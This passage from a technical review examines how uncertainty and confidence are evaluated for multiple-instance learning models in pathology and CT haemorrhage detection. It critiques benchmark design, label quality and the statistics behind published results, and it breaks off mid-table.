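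Survival times are a further problem because some are only partly known. If a patient is alive at the last check-up, we know only that they survived at least until then. *Conformalized survival analysis* (2023) addressed this problem in statistics, and *A Multi-Cohort Validation of Censoring-Aware Conformal Lower Predictive Bounds* (2026) concerns survival models in pathology. A lower bound is a time that a patient should outlive with a chosen probability, which suits data where some survival times are known only to exceed a certain value.

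### Why the guarantee does not reach the patches

Step 2 of the method needs the true label of every calibration case. A MIL developer has these labels for slides but not for the patches on positive slides.

Giving each patch the label of its slide does not solve the problem. If 50 of a slide's 10,000 patches contain tumour, 9,950 normal patches are labelled "tumour" in the calibration set. Most "tumour" patches used for calibration then look normal, so the method almost never rules out tumour for a new patch. The guarantee still holds, but it applies to the slide's label, not to what the patch contains.

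Healthy slides offer a partial solution, because all their patches are known to be normal. A developer could use them to limit how often the method wrongly rules out "normal". But the limit would apply only to patches like those on healthy slides. Inflamed tissue that occurs only around tumours would not be exchangeable with them and is the tissue most likely to cause false alarms. Neighbouring patches also resemble each other, so a million patches from 100 healthy slides provide much less information than a million independent observations.

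Healthy slides also cannot be used to limit how much tumour a method misses. A method that labelled every patch on the slide above "normal" would meet a 99% guarantee averaged over those patches but miss the entire tumour. Preventing this requires a separate guarantee for tumour patches, calibrated on patches that an expert has labelled as tumour.

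## Tests on patches and slices that experts have labelled

Conformal prediction needs labelled patches, and a few collections have them. Researchers can also use these labels to test patch confidence directly. They train a model on bag labels alone, use it to score every instance in the test bags, and then compare the scores with the experts' labels. This gives each instance a prediction, a confidence and a record of whether the prediction was right, so measures such as error-ranking AUROC can be computed as they are for slides.

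The instance labels have to stay out of both training and the choice of settings. Ma and colleagues gave their method the true share of positive digits in their synthetic bags. A hospital with only slide labels would not know the equivalent share of positive patches. On real slides, they searched over several values instead.

CAMELYON16 is the usual test for tissue slides. Its official test set has 129 slides, 49 of them with tumour. BRACS is a collection of benign, atypical and malignant breast tissue. *Understanding the Impact of Deep Learning Model Parameters* reports that it has 547 slides from 189 patients and that three pathologists annotated it. The labels cover selected regions, and *Adaptive diagnostic reasoning framework for pathology with multimodal large language models* counts 4,539 of them from 387 slides. Tissue outside these regions may not be benign, so a test that treats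 it as negative can count correct scores as errors.

Many other collections can't be used for these tests because they lack expert labels for individual patches or slices. The TCGA lung cancer slides, for example, have no patch labels (*Denoising Mutual Knowledge Distillation in Bi-Directional Multiple Instance Learning*, 2025). Synthetic bags of digits or photographs avoid the problem because every image has a known label.

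### From outlines to patch labels

Pathologists outline tumours, but the test needs a label for each patch, so it needs a rule for patches that are part tumour and part normal. Ma and colleagues call a patch positive if cancer covers at least 25% of it. In PatchCamelyon, a public set of patches of 96 by 96 pixels cut from CAMELYON16, a patch is positive if its central square of 32 by 32 pixels contains at least one pixel of tumour, according to *Evolved Explainable Classifications for Lymph Node Metastases* (2020).

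The rule for labelling a patch positive matters most for small metastases. Suppose a square metastasis 1 mm wide lies on a grid of patches 0.25 mm wide, shifted by half a patch in both directions. It covers 9 patches completely, half of each of 12 others and a quarter of each of 4 more. The 25% rule gives 25 positive patches, a 50% rule gives 21, and a rule that requires a patch to be full of tumour gives 9. A model that flags only the 9 full patches makes 16 errors under the 25% rule and none under the full-patch rule.

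Patch size also affects the labels. Ma and colleagues used patches about half a millimetre wide. A cluster of isolated tumour cells 0.2 mm wide would cover at most about 15% of such a patch, so the 25% rule would label the patch normal. If a model correctly flagged the cluster, the test would count a false positive.

### Which number counts as the patch score

Keshvarikhojasteh and colleagues' comparison showed that attention scores and patch probabilities from the same model can conflict. Researchers disagree about whether some models have a patch score. *Denoising Mutual Knowledge Distillation in Bi-Directional Multiple Instance Learning* gives no patch results for TransMIL on CAMELYON16 because TransMIL mixes the features of different patches. Lolos and colleagues combined TransMIL's attention maps across its layers and got a patch AUROC of 0.80 on the same dataset.

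The term "attention score" can refer to different numbers. *Statistical Testing for Multiple Instance Learning via Selective Inference* (Hashimoto, Nishino and colleagues, 2026) uses a model in which a sigmoid maps each raw attention value to between 0 and 1 before the softmax. The largest weight on a slide is therefore always less than 2.72 times the smallest, while the standard formula sets no fixed limit on this ratio.

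Softmax weights are also hard to compare between slides. Suppose 5,000 tumour patches on one slide share all the attention equally, so each has a weight of 0.0002. On a healthy slide with 1,000 equally weighted patches, each has a weight of 0.001. Attention separates tumour from normal tissue perfectly on the first slide, but a test that pools both slides ranks every healthy patch on the second above every tumour patch on the first.

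High attention may not identify the patches a model's predictions depend on. Li and Su (2026), in *GCE-MIL*, report that keeping only the selected patches lowered macro-F1, a class-averaged measure of slide classification, by 0.078, and that removing those patches barely changed the predictions.

### Error ranking on CAMELYON16

Liu and Ji ran the most direct test of patch uncertainty on tissue. They cut each slide into an average of 11,753 patches, trained every model five times, and measured whether wrong patch predictions had lower confidence than right ones. The standard attention model had a patch accuracy of 96.07%, but its confidence distinguished wrong predictions from right ones no better than chance (AUROC 0.499).

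The accuracy is also unimpressive, because a rule that calls every patch normal would score about the same. Liu and Ji report that about 97.7% of patches are normal, but they don't say whether this figure is for the test slides. The share in the test slides is probably closer to 96%, since four models that used attention scores all had accuracies between 96.05% and 96.08%. The attention weights on a slide sum to one, so at most one patch can have a weight above 0.5, and a test that treats the weights as tumour probabilities counts practically every patch as normal.

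If a model calls every patch normal, the error-ranking AUROC measures only whether tumour patches get more attention than normal ones, because the model's errors are the tumour patches and its confidence is lowest where attention is highest. Liu and Ji's figures fit this explanation. For the ensemble, dropout and evidential models, attention separated tumour from normal patches with AUROCs of 0.503, 0.563 and 0.454, and the error-ranking AUROCs were nearly the same, at 0.496, 0.564 and 0.454.

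The attention scores therefore failed to locate the tumour in this test, although the networks had learned to recognise it. When Liu and Ji instead scored each patch with g(f(x)), which applies the slide classifier to a single patch, the AUROC for separating tumour from normal patches rose to between 0.94 and 0.95 for the same three kinds of model.

The table shows how this affected error ranking. The AUGRC values are approximate because they are calculated from the published averages using the formula given earlier. Lower values are better.

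| Model; patch score | Patch accuracy | Error-ranking AUROC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard attention model; attention | 96.1% | 0.499 | 0.020 |
| Ensemble; attention | 96.1% | 0.496 | 0.020 |
| Dropout; attention | 96.1% | 0.564 | 0.017 |
| Evidential; attention | 96.1% | 0.454 | 0.021 |
| Ensemble; g(f(x)) | 89.4% | 0.864 | 0.019 |
| Dropout; g(f(x)) | 94.1% | 0.888 | 0.008 |
| Evidential; g(f(x)) | 87.5% | 0.873 | 0.022 |
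| Bayes-MIL | 97.3% | 0.821 | 0.005 |
| MIREL | 97.8% | 0.779 | 0.005 |

Bayes-MIL and MIREL both ranked errors far better than the attention scores did. Neither is clearly better than the other, because the gap between them is small compared with the variation between training runs (standard deviation 0.091 for Bayes-MIL and 0.057 for MIREL).

All three g(f(x)) models rank errors better than MIREL and Bayes-MIL, but they also make more of them. The evidential model gets 12.5% of patches wrong. Since only about 4% of patches contain tumour, most of these errors must be false alarms, roughly 1,000 on an average slide. AUGRC, which reflects both error ranking and error rate, favours MIREL and Bayes-MIL.

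The AUGRC ranking is a weak basis for comparing the models, though, because AUGRC counts false alarms and missed tumours equally, which favours models that flag very little. A rule that called every patch normal with the same confidence would score about 0.020, slightly better than the evidential g(f(x)) model, even though that model finds most of the tumour. Raising the cut-off above 0.5 would probably remove many of its false alarms.

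Liu and Ji also measured confidence by the highest class probability for ordinary models but by the highest α for evidential models. The highest α can differ greatly between patches with the same tumour probability.

### Digits and photographs

Liu and Ji repeated the test on two sets of synthetic bags of about ten images each. The positive images were handwritten nines in the first set and photographs of trucks in the second. Each cell gives the accuracy on single images and the error-ranking AUROC.

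| Model; instance score | Digits | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Standard attention model; attention | 75.0% / 0.613 | 76.9% / 0.603 |
| Standard attention model; g(f(x)) | 87.0% / 0.843 | 91.8% / 0.805 |
| Ensemble; g(f(x)) | 86.0% / 0.846 | 93.3% / 0.856 |
| Dropout; g(f(x)) | 88.9% / 0.852 | 92.6% / 0.827 |
| Evidential; g(f(x)) | 85.2% / 0.877 | 92.5% / 0.638 |
| Bayes-MIL | 91.6% / 0.822 | 65.1% / 0.724 |
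| MIREL | 87.7% / 0.907 | 93.2% / 0.664 |

The attention scores are again about as accurate as a constant answer. Half the digit bags are positive, and the share of nines in those positive bags varies roughly evenly between 0 and 1, so about a quarter of all images are nines. Calling every image "not a nine" would therefore be right about 75% of the time.

MIREL had the best error ranking on digits, but most of its lead over the standard model came from the choice of score. Scoring with g(f(x)) instead of attention raised the standard model's AUROC from 0.613 to 0.843 without retraining. Evidential training added another 0.034, and MIREL's residual added 0.031.

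On photographs, MIREL had an AUROC of 0.664, against 0.805 for the standard network using g(f(x)). Judging by the table, evidential training seems to have caused the drop, since it lowered the AUROC to 0.638 before the residual raised it slightly. Removing one regularising term from the loss also raised MIREL's AUROC to 0.731. Liu and Ji still rank MIREL first overall because they average error ranking with the detection of unfamiliar images, where it did better.

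The benefit also depended on the pooling rule. On digits, MIREL raised the error-ranking AUROC from 0.665 to 0.915 with mean pooling, but only from 0.819 to 0.842 with maximum pooling. This fits the earlier concern that a classifier trained on averages handles single instances poorly, since maximum pooling produces features closer to those of single instances. On photographs, MIREL lowered the AUROC slightly with both rules.

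A developer who already has an attention model should therefore try g(f(x)) first. It needs no extra computation, and it improved error ranking on all three datasets for every model that Liu and Ji tested both ways.

### SGPMIL and the calibration of attention

Lolos and colleagues tested their Gaussian-process method, SGPMIL, on patches from CAMELYON16 and BRACS. They rescaled attention to run from 0 to 1, treated it as a tumour probability, and compared it with the pathologists' annotations. The table gives patch accuracy, AUROC for separating positive from negative patches, and adaptive calibration error. MixMIL, another probabilistic method, has a largely linear design.

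| Model | CAMELYON16 | BRACS |
|---|---|---|
| SGPMIL | 0.910 / 0.979 / 0.059 | 0.765 / 0.899 / 0.050 |
| AGP | 0.864 / 0.950 / 0.046 | 0.718 / 0.832 / 0.188 |
| Standard attention model | 0.775 / 0.910 / 0.191 | 0.514 / 0.560 / 0.062 |
| TransMIL | 0.578 / 0.803 / 0.110 | 0.696 / 0.852 / 0.188 |
| Bayes-MIL | 0.787 / 0.855 / 0.166 | 0.568 / 0.684 / 0.096 |
| MixMIL | 0.563 / 0.670 / 0.256 | 0.509 / 0.528 / 0.033 |

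SGPMIL's accuracy of 91.0% on CAMELYON16 is not comparable with the 96% in Liu and Ji's test. Lolos and colleagues report each model's accuracy at its best threshold. The figure is almost certainly balanced accuracy, for which chance is 50%, because ordinary accuracy at the best threshold could hardly fall below the score for calling every patch normal. Choosing the threshold by the test result also makes every model look somewhat better than it would in use.

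SGPMIL located the annotated tissue best on both collections. The standard attention model also did well on CAMELYON16, with an AUROC of 0.910, but attention performed at chance in Liu and Ji's test on the same collection. Lolos and colleagues used UNI features and a lower magnification, which may explain part of the difference. The rest may come from comparing raw softmax weights across slides.

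The calibration results are much harder to interpret. MixMIL had the lowest calibration error on BRACS, although it barely distinguished positive patches from negative ones. Lolos and colleagues recognise this and claim only that SGPMIL is the best calibrated of the methods that perform clearly better than chance.

CAMELYON16 has the same problem. A model that gave every patch a tumour probability of zero would have a calibration error equal to the share of tumour patches. That share is about 0.02 by Liu and Ji's count. Ma and colleagues found 8,117 positive patches among 164,191, which is about 0.05. If SGPMIL was tested on all patches from all test slides, both values would be lower than its calibration error of 0.059.

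Rescaling also makes a patch's score, which is read as its probability of being tumour, depend on the weights of other patches. Suppose a slide has five tumour patches with weights of 0.18 and five normal ones with weights of 0.02. Rescaling gives every tumour patch a score of 1 and every normal patch a score of 0. If one tumour patch instead has a weight of 0.30 and the other four have 0.15, those four drop to a score of 0.46, although every tumour patch still ranks above every normal one.

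If scores are rescaled separately for each slide, each of the 80 healthy slides in the test set would have at least one patch with a score of 1. These errors would hardly affect the average calibration error, because it covers a very large number of patches, but a pathologist would look at those patches first.

Models that rank patches almost equally well can still differ in calibration. In the same study, two variants of the model had patch AUROCs of 0.970 and 0.973 on CAMELYON16, but calibration errors of 0.103 and 0.051. The variants differed mainly in that one used a simplified way of sampling the attention values.

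Calibration concerns only whether scores match observed frequencies, wherever the scores come from. To justify the term "calibrated", the match has to hold for the scores a pathologist will act on, and on new slides. A better approach would be to learn the relation between attention and tumour frequency on one set of expert-labelled slides and test it on another.

The patch test also leaves out the spread of the sampled attention values, which distinguishes SGPMIL from ordinary attention. Lolos and colleagues evaluated only the average of these values, so the results do not show whether a wide spread marks the patches that the model gets wrong. They did make this comparison for slides. On BRACS and on PANDA, a collection of prostate biopsies, predicted probabilities varied more between samples for misclassified slides than for correctly classified ones. The difference was statistically significant,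 but that is not enough to call the uncertainty "well-calibrated", as they do.

Hashimoto and colleagues instead use attention to choose patches for a statistical test. For each high-attention patch, the method finds similar patches in a separate set of normal tissue, picks a typical one, and tests whether the two differ significantly. An ordinary test would be invalid because the data determined which patches to compare, so the method calculates the p-value conditional on both choices. It controlled the false positive rate in experiments on synthetic data and handwritten digits.

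Healthy slides can supply the normal patches for this test without any outlines, which makes it practical. But a small p-value means only that a patch differs from its normal reference. Harmless inflammation or a staining artefact could also cause such a difference, so the p-value is not a probability of tumour.

### Haemorrhage on CT slices

Head CT has far more expert labels than pathology. *Smooth Attention for Deep Multiple Instance Learning* (2023) treats the scan as the bag and its slices as the instances, so researchers can train on the scan labels and keep the slice labels for testing.

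The main source of slice labels is a public collection of more than 25,000 scans from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA). *A Resource-Efficient Hybrid Deep Learning Framework with External Validation* reports that 60 experts annotated the collection. *Accurate and Efficient Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection and Subtype Classification* reports that they had no access to the patients' medical history or earlier scans, so some labels may differ from what a radiologist would conclude in practice.

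The constant-answer problem is milder here than on CAMELYON16, but it remains. *Label-efficient deep semantic segmentation of intracranial hemorrhages in CT-scans* reports bleeding in 107,933 of 752,803 slices (14.3%), so a model that always predicted no bleeding would be right on 85.7% of slices.

Several groups have applied Gaussian-process MIL to CT haemorrhage, and *Hyperbolic Secant representation of the logistic function* (2024) continues that work. A good slice AUROC shows that such a model finds bleeding, but not that it is more uncertain on the slices it gets wrong. Researchers can test this link between uncertainty and error on thousands of scans in the RSNA collection, compared with 129 test slides in CAMELYON16.

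Slice labels are also ambiguous near the edges of a bleed. A bleed may be obvious on slice 15 but barely visible on slices 12 and 18, where experts can disagree about whether it is present. Slice labels do not show where on the slice the bleeding is, so a model can be counted as correct even if it flagged the slice because of a harmless calcification elsewhere on it.

CQ500, a smaller collection from India, originally had labels only for whole scans, but finer labels now exist. *Cross-Dataset Generalization of Deep Learning-Based Detectors for Intracranial Hemorrhage Subtype Localization* describes an extension called BHX, which contains 23,531 annotated bleeds on 15,075 images. A radiology resident and a neuroradiologist have also outlined the bleeding in 51 CQ500 scans. Researchers could use these labels to check whether a confident slice prediction is based on the right part of the image.

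### Errors in the outlines

Expert labels can be wrong, and a few wrong labels can ruin an error-ranking test. Suppose a model makes 100 real errors and gives all of them lower confidence than any correct prediction, so its AUROC is 1. If the experts' outlines miss a small metastasis covering 100 patches, and the model flags them all with very high confidence, the test counts these 100 correct predictions as errors and the measured AUROC falls to 0.5.

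Students and pathologists at two Dutch hospitals drew and checked the CAMELYON16 outlines. *Computational methods for metastasis detection in lymph nodes* describes these annotations as partial. Ling, Lei and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Comprehensive Benchmark for Pathological Lymph Node Metastasis in Breast Cancer*, checked all 1,399 CAMELYON slides and found that many outlines were inaccurate and some were missing. They corrected the outlines and removed 49 slides. CAMELYON16 went from 399 slides to 386, and its tumour slides, which matter most for patch tests, from 160 to 148.

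Eight of the remaining CAMELYON16 slides contain only isolated tumour cells. Ma and colleagues use large patches and a 25% rule, so such a slide could be labelled "tumour" but have no positive patches.

The corrections make the outlines more trustworthy, but removing 49 slides makes the collection less suitable for testing uncertainty. Of the removed slides, 26 showed effects of earlier treatment, 12 were blurred and 4 had suspicious areas that were hard to classify. A good uncertainty score should be high on these slides, so it would be better to keep them as a separate test set, with the blurred and ambiguous areas marked.

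When Ling and colleagues compared slide classifiers on CAMELYON17 before and after the corrections, the ranking changed somewhat, but the same model ranked first both times. They did not repeat any patch-level tests, so it is unclear how much the results of Liu and Ji or Lolos and colleagues would change.

Labels for normal tissue would also help researchers see which kinds of harmless tissue cause confident false alarms. *Pixel-level annotations of context region for trustworthy diagnosis* adds detailed labels to 73 CAMELYON16 training images, including regions outside the metastases and artefacts. Researchers would first have to leave these images out of training.

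### Many patches, few slides

Liu and Ji's CAMELYON16 test covers about 1.5 million patches, but they come from only 129 slides. Patches from the same slide share a patient, a stain and a scanner, so the model tends to be right or wrong on many of them together. With n patches per slide and a correlation of ρ between the verdicts on two patches from the same slide, the number of independent observations is roughly

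total patches / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

With 11,753 patches per slide and a correlation of only 0.1, the 1.5 million patches provide about as much information as 1,300 independent ones. A confidence interval calculated as if every patch were independent would be about 34 times too narrow.

The solution is to resample slides instead of patches. A researcher draws 129 slides at random from the test set, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. Each drawn slide brings all its patches. The researcher computes the error-ranking AUROC, repeats the procedure 1,000 times, and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of results. If patients contribute several slides, the researcher should draw patients instead of slides.

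Liu and Ji trained each model five times and tested it on the same slides, so their standard deviations show how much the result depends on the random seed and do not replace such an interval. The significance tests by Lolos and colleagues on BRACS have the same limitation, since all five runs use the same test slides. A small p-value there suggests that SGPMIL would score higher again with other seeds, but not necessarily with other patients.

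Large tumours can also dominate the pooled result. Ma and colleagues found that in most CAMELYON16 tumour slides, fewer than 1% of the patches were positive, while a few slides had far more. If one slide has 5,000 tumour patches and 20 others have 50 each, a model that detects all of the large tumour and none of the small ones still finds 83% of the tumour patches. Scoring each slide separately would show that the model failed on 20 of the 21 slides.

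## Tests on unfamiliar data: other hospitals, scanners and organs

Most of the patch tests used slides from the same hospitals and scanners as the training slides. In practice, a model is also used on slides from other laboratories, and sometimes on types of tissue that were not in its training data. Researchers therefore test whether its uncertainty rises on such slides.

A score can detect unfamiliar data perfectly and still be useless for finding errors. Suppose a laboratory runs a model on 100 slides from its old scanner and 100 from a new one, and the model gets five wrong in each group. If the score marks every slide from the new scanner as uncertain and every other slide as certain, its AUROC is 1 for detecting the new scanner but only 0.5 for ranking errors. A pathologist who reviewed the flagged slides would read 100 slides to find five errors and would miss the other five.

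If the model instead got 20 of the new scanner's slides wrong, the same score would have an error-ranking AUROC of 0.67. The value of detecting unfamiliar slides depends on how much worse the model does on them, and a detection test alone does not measure that.

### Three ways to build an unfamiliar test set

The simplest design adds slides of another organ. It needs no diagnoses, only the source of each slide. But researchers cannot count errors, because "does this lymph node contain a metastasis?" has no meaningful answer for a prostate slide. The slides also differ in more than the organ. In Liu and Ji's test, the prostate slides came from other laboratories and had 3,484 patches on average, compared with 11,753 for the lymph node slides. A good result therefore does not show which of these differences the uncertainty score responds to.

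A more realistic test involves an unexpected disease in the expected organ. In *Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection in Digital Pathology Using Multi-Head Convolutional Neural Networks*, Linmans, van der Laak and Litjens (2020) tried to detect lymphoma, a cancer of the lymphatic system, in lymph nodes from breast cancer patients. A model trained to find breast cancer metastases could correctly answer "no metastasis" for a patient who also has lymphoma, so a warning would be valuable even though the model made no error on its own task.

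The second design adds artificial blur or colour changes to ordinary test slides. The original labels still apply, so researchers can measure the model's errors as well as how well it detects the altered slides. They can also increase the distortion step by step to see whether uncertainty rises with it. However, artificial distortion may not resemble the real differences between laboratories.

The third design uses real slides with known diagnoses from another hospital or scanner. It is the closest to actual use and lets researchers test accuracy, calibration and error ranking. But hospitals also differ in their patients, so the new slides may be harder or easier for reasons unrelated to the scanner.

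### MIREL on prostate slides

Liu and Ji trained each model on CAMELYON16 five times and tested its slide-level confidence in two ways. The first test measured how well confidence separated correct predictions from errors on the 129 CAMELYON16 test slides. The second measured how well confidence separated those slides from 449 prostate slides. The table gives the mean AUROC and standard deviation over the five runs.

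| Model | Error ranking | Detecting prostate slides | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard attention model | 0.721 ± 0.017 | 0.419 ± 0.029 | 0.570 |
| Ensemble | 0.704 ± 0.018 | 0.396 ± 0.033 | 0.550 |
| Dropout | 0.675 ± 0.059 | 0.457 ± 0.055 | 0.566 |
| Bayes-MIL | 0.669 ± 0.067 | 0.488 ± 0.080 | 0.578 |
| Evidential | 0.575 ± 0.081 | 0.724 ± 0.120 | 0.650 |
| MIREL | 0.616 ± 0.069 | 0.825 ± 0.083 | 0.721 |

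MIREL was by far the best at detecting prostate slides, but it was worse than the standard attention model at ranking errors. Liu and Ji's headline figure is the average of the two tests, which rose by 15 points because MIREL gained 41 points on detection and lost 10 on error ranking. The standard model would be the better choice for a hospital that gave error ranking more than about 80% of the weight.

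The standard model's AUROC of 0.419 means that it was usually more confident about a prostate slide than about a lymph node slide. A laboratory that used this confidence to reject foreign tissue would tend to reject the lymph nodes first.

Even with MIREL's AUROC of 0.825, a laboratory could accept most of the unfamiliar slides. *Uncertainty estimation of weakly supervised predictive models for out-of-distribution detection*, a thesis from the University of British Columbia, reports a more practical measure for MIL models, called FPR95. It is usually defined as the share of unfamiliar slides accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of familiar ones. If the scores for familiar and unfamiliar slides followed bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.825 would mean an FPR95 of about 63%, so the laboratory would accept nearly two-thirds of the prostate slides.

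Part of MIREL's loss in error ranking may come from the score used. For the evidential models, Liu and Ji used the sum of the α values to detect prostate slides but the highest α to rank errors. The highest α rates a prediction with α = (50, 50), where both classes are equally likely, as more confident than one with α = (1, 9), where the expected tumour probability is 0.9. Ranking the slides by expected probability would show how much of the loss remains.

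### What 17 errors can show

All the models in the table classified about 87% of the test slides correctly, so each made about 17 errors. Error-ranking AUROC is an average over those errors, so if a model's confidence in one of them changed from the lowest of all slides to the highest, its AUROC would fall by 1/17, or about 0.06. A common approximation gives a 95% interval of about ±0.15 around each value. The standard model's true AUROC could therefore be between about 0.58 and 0.86, and MIREL's between about 0.47 and 0.77.

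As in the patch tests, the standard deviations in the table reflect only variation between random seeds. *Reliable Benchmarking of Artifact Detection in Computational Pathology* (2026) distinguishes the uncertainty a model outputs from the uncertainty of a published result, which is how much that result would change with other test cases, another training seed or another split of the data.

The results on Liu and Ji's photographs are stronger evidence that the trade-off is real, because that test set had 2,000 bags and the models made roughly 150 errors. With MIREL, bag-level error ranking fell from 0.862 to 0.784, while AUROC for detecting two kinds of foreign image rose from 0.656 to 0.887 and from 0.634 to 0.772. The drop in error ranking came from evidential training, because MIREL's extra patch training left the bag classifier unchanged on this dataset. But better detection doesn't always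 make error ranking worse, since on handwritten digits MIREL improved detection with almost no loss in error ranking (0.869 against 0.866).

### Blur and stain changes at three strengths

Liu and Ji also made three noisy copies of the CAMELYON16 test slides by blurring the patches or changing their stain colours. The table shows how well slide-level confidence separated the noisy slides from the originals.

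| Model | Mildest noise | Medium noise | Strongest noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard attention model | 0.509 | 0.519 | 0.545 |
| Ensemble | 0.507 | 0.524 | 0.536 |
| Dropout | 0.505 | 0.525 | 0.527 |
| Bayes-MIL | 0.502 | 0.522 | 0.774 |
| Evidential | 0.515 | 0.575 | 0.727 |
| MIREL | 0.520 | 0.590 | 0.748 |

Every method was close to chance at detecting the mildest noise. Only the two evidential methods reacted much to the medium noise. The standard model, the ensemble and dropout barely reacted even to the strongest noise. Bayes-MIL did best on the strongest noise, although it had been close to chance at detecting prostate slides. Results for one kind of unfamiliar data therefore do not predict results for another.

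A value near 0.5 is not necessarily a failure. If mild blur leaves every diagnosis unchanged, a warning would only waste a pathologist's time. But a model that stays confident under noise gets the same poor score whether it remains accurate or starts missing tumours. Liu and Ji could have checked whether the models made more errors on the noisy slides, since the original labels still apply, but they report only detection.

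AUROC can also miss a small but consistent effect. If the confidences of the original slides are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, and the noise lowers every one by 0.01, the AUROC is only 0.52, about the same as MIREL's on the mildest noise. Comparing each noisy slide with its original would reveal the change. A hospital has no clean copy for comparison, so the AUROC is closer to the conditions there, but the paired comparison would show researchers whether the model reacts to the noise at all.

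### Early tests in real hospitals

The first benchmarks of this kind in pathology mostly tested patch classifiers trained on expert outlines, which gave the models more information than a MIL model gets. Linmans and colleagues compared deep ensembles with multi-head networks, which save computation by giving a single network several output layers. Both could detect lymphoma in lymph nodes. In 2023, Linmans and others published a wider comparison of uncertainty methods, focused on detecting foreign tissue in breast and prostate slides.

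Pocevičiūtė, Eilertsen and colleagues (2021), in *Generalisation effects of predictive uncertainty estimation in deep learning for digital pathology*, measured how well uncertainty separates wrong predictions from correct ones. They trained five networks on CAMELYON16 patches and tested them on the official test slides and 114 slides from a Swedish hospital. They also tried test-time augmentation, which runs one network on many slightly altered copies of each patch. The table gives the error-ranking AUROC for patches.

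| Method and uncertainty score | CAMELYON16 | Swedish hospital |
|---|---|---|
| One network, softmax probability | 0.798 | 0.779 |
| Ensemble, average probability | 0.818 | 0.791 |
| Ensemble, mutual information | 0.828 | 0.769 |
| Test-time augmentation, average probability | 0.807 | 0.788 |
| Dropout, average probability | 0.626 | 0.622 |

The ensemble's advantage over a single network was small and shrank at the new hospital. Mutual information, which measures disagreement among the five networks, performed best on familiar slides but worse than plain softmax on the Swedish ones. One would hope for the opposite, since the usual argument for measuring disagreement is that it should reveal unfamiliar input.

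Dropout did poorly everywhere, but this is weak evidence about dropout in general. Averaging 50 dropout runs lowered the AUROC for finding tumour patches from 0.975 to 0.806, so the dropout setting had made the classifier itself much worse. The abstract claims that uncertainty detects 70% to 90% of errors, but those figures appear to be AUROC values, not the percentage of errors detected.

The most worrying result had more to do with the type of cancer than with the change of hospital. Pocevičiūtė and colleagues split the Swedish tumour patches into ductal carcinoma, the most common type of breast cancer, and lobular carcinoma, which makes up roughly 10% of cases and spreads in a less obvious pattern. They tested both types with the same set of healthy patches. With a threshold of 0.5, the network got 6% of patches wrong in the ductal test and 18% in the lobular one. Its confidence was also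 a much poorer guide to which predictions were wrong in the lobular test, with the ensemble's error-ranking AUROC falling from 0.842 to 0.678. A check for unfamiliar scanners would not have helped, since both types came from the same hospital.

*Benchmarking Common Uncertainty Estimation Methods with Histopathological Images under Domain Shift* (Mehrtens, Kurz and colleagues, 2023) separated the effect of a new hospital from that of a new scanner. It used the 50 CAMELYON17 slides with tumour outlines, which come from five hospitals and three types of scanner. In the "weak" shift, the two new hospitals used a type of scanner that had also produced some of the training slides. In the "strong" shift, all the training slides came from one type of scanner and the two new hospitals used the other types.

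The table shows the area under a curve of balanced accuracy against the share of patches rejected as uncertain, where higher is better. Variational inference, the last method, learns a distribution for each network weight.

| Method | Strong shift, familiar hospitals | Weak shift, new hospitals | Strong shift, new hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 0.906 | 0.938 | 0.940 |
| Ensemble | 0.918 | 0.935 | 0.964 |
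| Dropout | 0.886 | 0.947 | 0.961 |
| Test-time augmentation | 0.932 | 0.931 | 0.961 |
| Ensemble with variational inference | 0.896 | 0.946 | 0.974 |

The ensemble with variational inference performed best at the new hospitals with new scanners, but it did worse than a single ordinary network at familiar hospitals. A laboratory that chose its method by testing on its own slides would therefore have rejected it. Mehrtens and colleagues conclude that no method was best in every setting, but they recommend ensembles because these usually improved on single networks.

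All five methods scored higher on slides from new hospitals with unfamiliar scanners than on slides from the familiar hospitals. An unfamiliar scanner is unlikely to improve a model's scores, so the slides from the new hospitals were probably easier. The familiar test set had only two slides from each of three hospitals, so a chance difference in difficulty is likely. Comparing methods on the same slides is still fair, but comparing one method's scores across hospitals does not isolate the effect of the scanner.

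Calibration error rose strongly at the new hospitals, so the cost-based referral rule would be unreliable at a new hospital. None of the more elaborate methods prevented this rise. A single ordinary network and an ensemble of such networks were the best calibrated there.

Mehrtens and colleagues also ran one test with a true MIL model. They trained CLAM to predict microsatellite instability (MSI) from colorectal cancer slides and tested it on 60 slides from two other institutions. Rejecting the most uncertain slides raised accuracy, and ensembles helped while dropout did not. But the model was weak, with an AUROC of 0.717, and only 59 of the study's 322 slides had MSI. When one class is this rare, accuracy can rise simply because the model rejects most of the slides that might belong to it.

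### Training foundation models to agree

Pathology foundation models make it harder to tell which data is unfamiliar. Virchow2, for example, was trained on 3.1 million slides at several magnifications, so a stain or organ missing from the small MIL classifier's training data may have been in the training data of the network that computes its features. Foundation models have also made some of the old test sets too easy. Tchokponhoue, Idri and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Pathology Foundation Models via Deep Mutual Learning*, report that most methods now misclassify fewer than 3% of the CAMELYON16 test slides, or at most three of 129, compared with about 17 in Liu and Ji's test. They therefore left CAMELYON16 out of their ordinary test of error ranking.

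Their method, DICE, trains five attention-based classifiers together, each on the features of a different foundation model. CALIFUSE also uses five foundation models, but it trains the classifiers separately and treats their disagreement as a warning. DICE instead rewards the classifiers for agreeing. With K classifiers, the loss for classifier k is

cross-entropy + 1/(K − 1) × Σ_(j ≠ k) KL(p_j ‖ p_k)

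where p_k is its set of class probabilities. The KL term is zero when two classifiers give the same probabilities and grows as they diverge. The full version of DICE adds a penalty that pulls the five slide representations towards each other. The final prediction is the average of the five, and its entropy is the uncertainty score.

Tchokponhoue and colleagues prove that, for K classifiers, the mutual information, their measure of epistemic uncertainty, is at most (K − 1)/K² times the sum of the classifiers' KL terms. If two classifiers give tumour probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, the mutual information is 0.10 and the limit is 0.22. Training that reduces the KL terms therefore also reduces the measured epistemic uncertainty.

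The classifiers can still disagree on unfamiliar slides despite the proof, because training reduces the KL terms only on the training slides. Disagreement on unfamiliar slides is useful. Tchokponhoue and colleagues acknowledge that too much alignment may harm the uncertainty estimates.

DICE was tested on CAMELYON16, CAMELYON17 and PANDA. The PANDA task is to assign one of six grades to a prostate biopsy. The table gives the negative log-likelihood (lower is better) on slides from the same collection as the training data.

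| Method | PANDA | CAMELYON16 | CAMELYON17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 alone | 0.580 | 0.148 | 0.586 |
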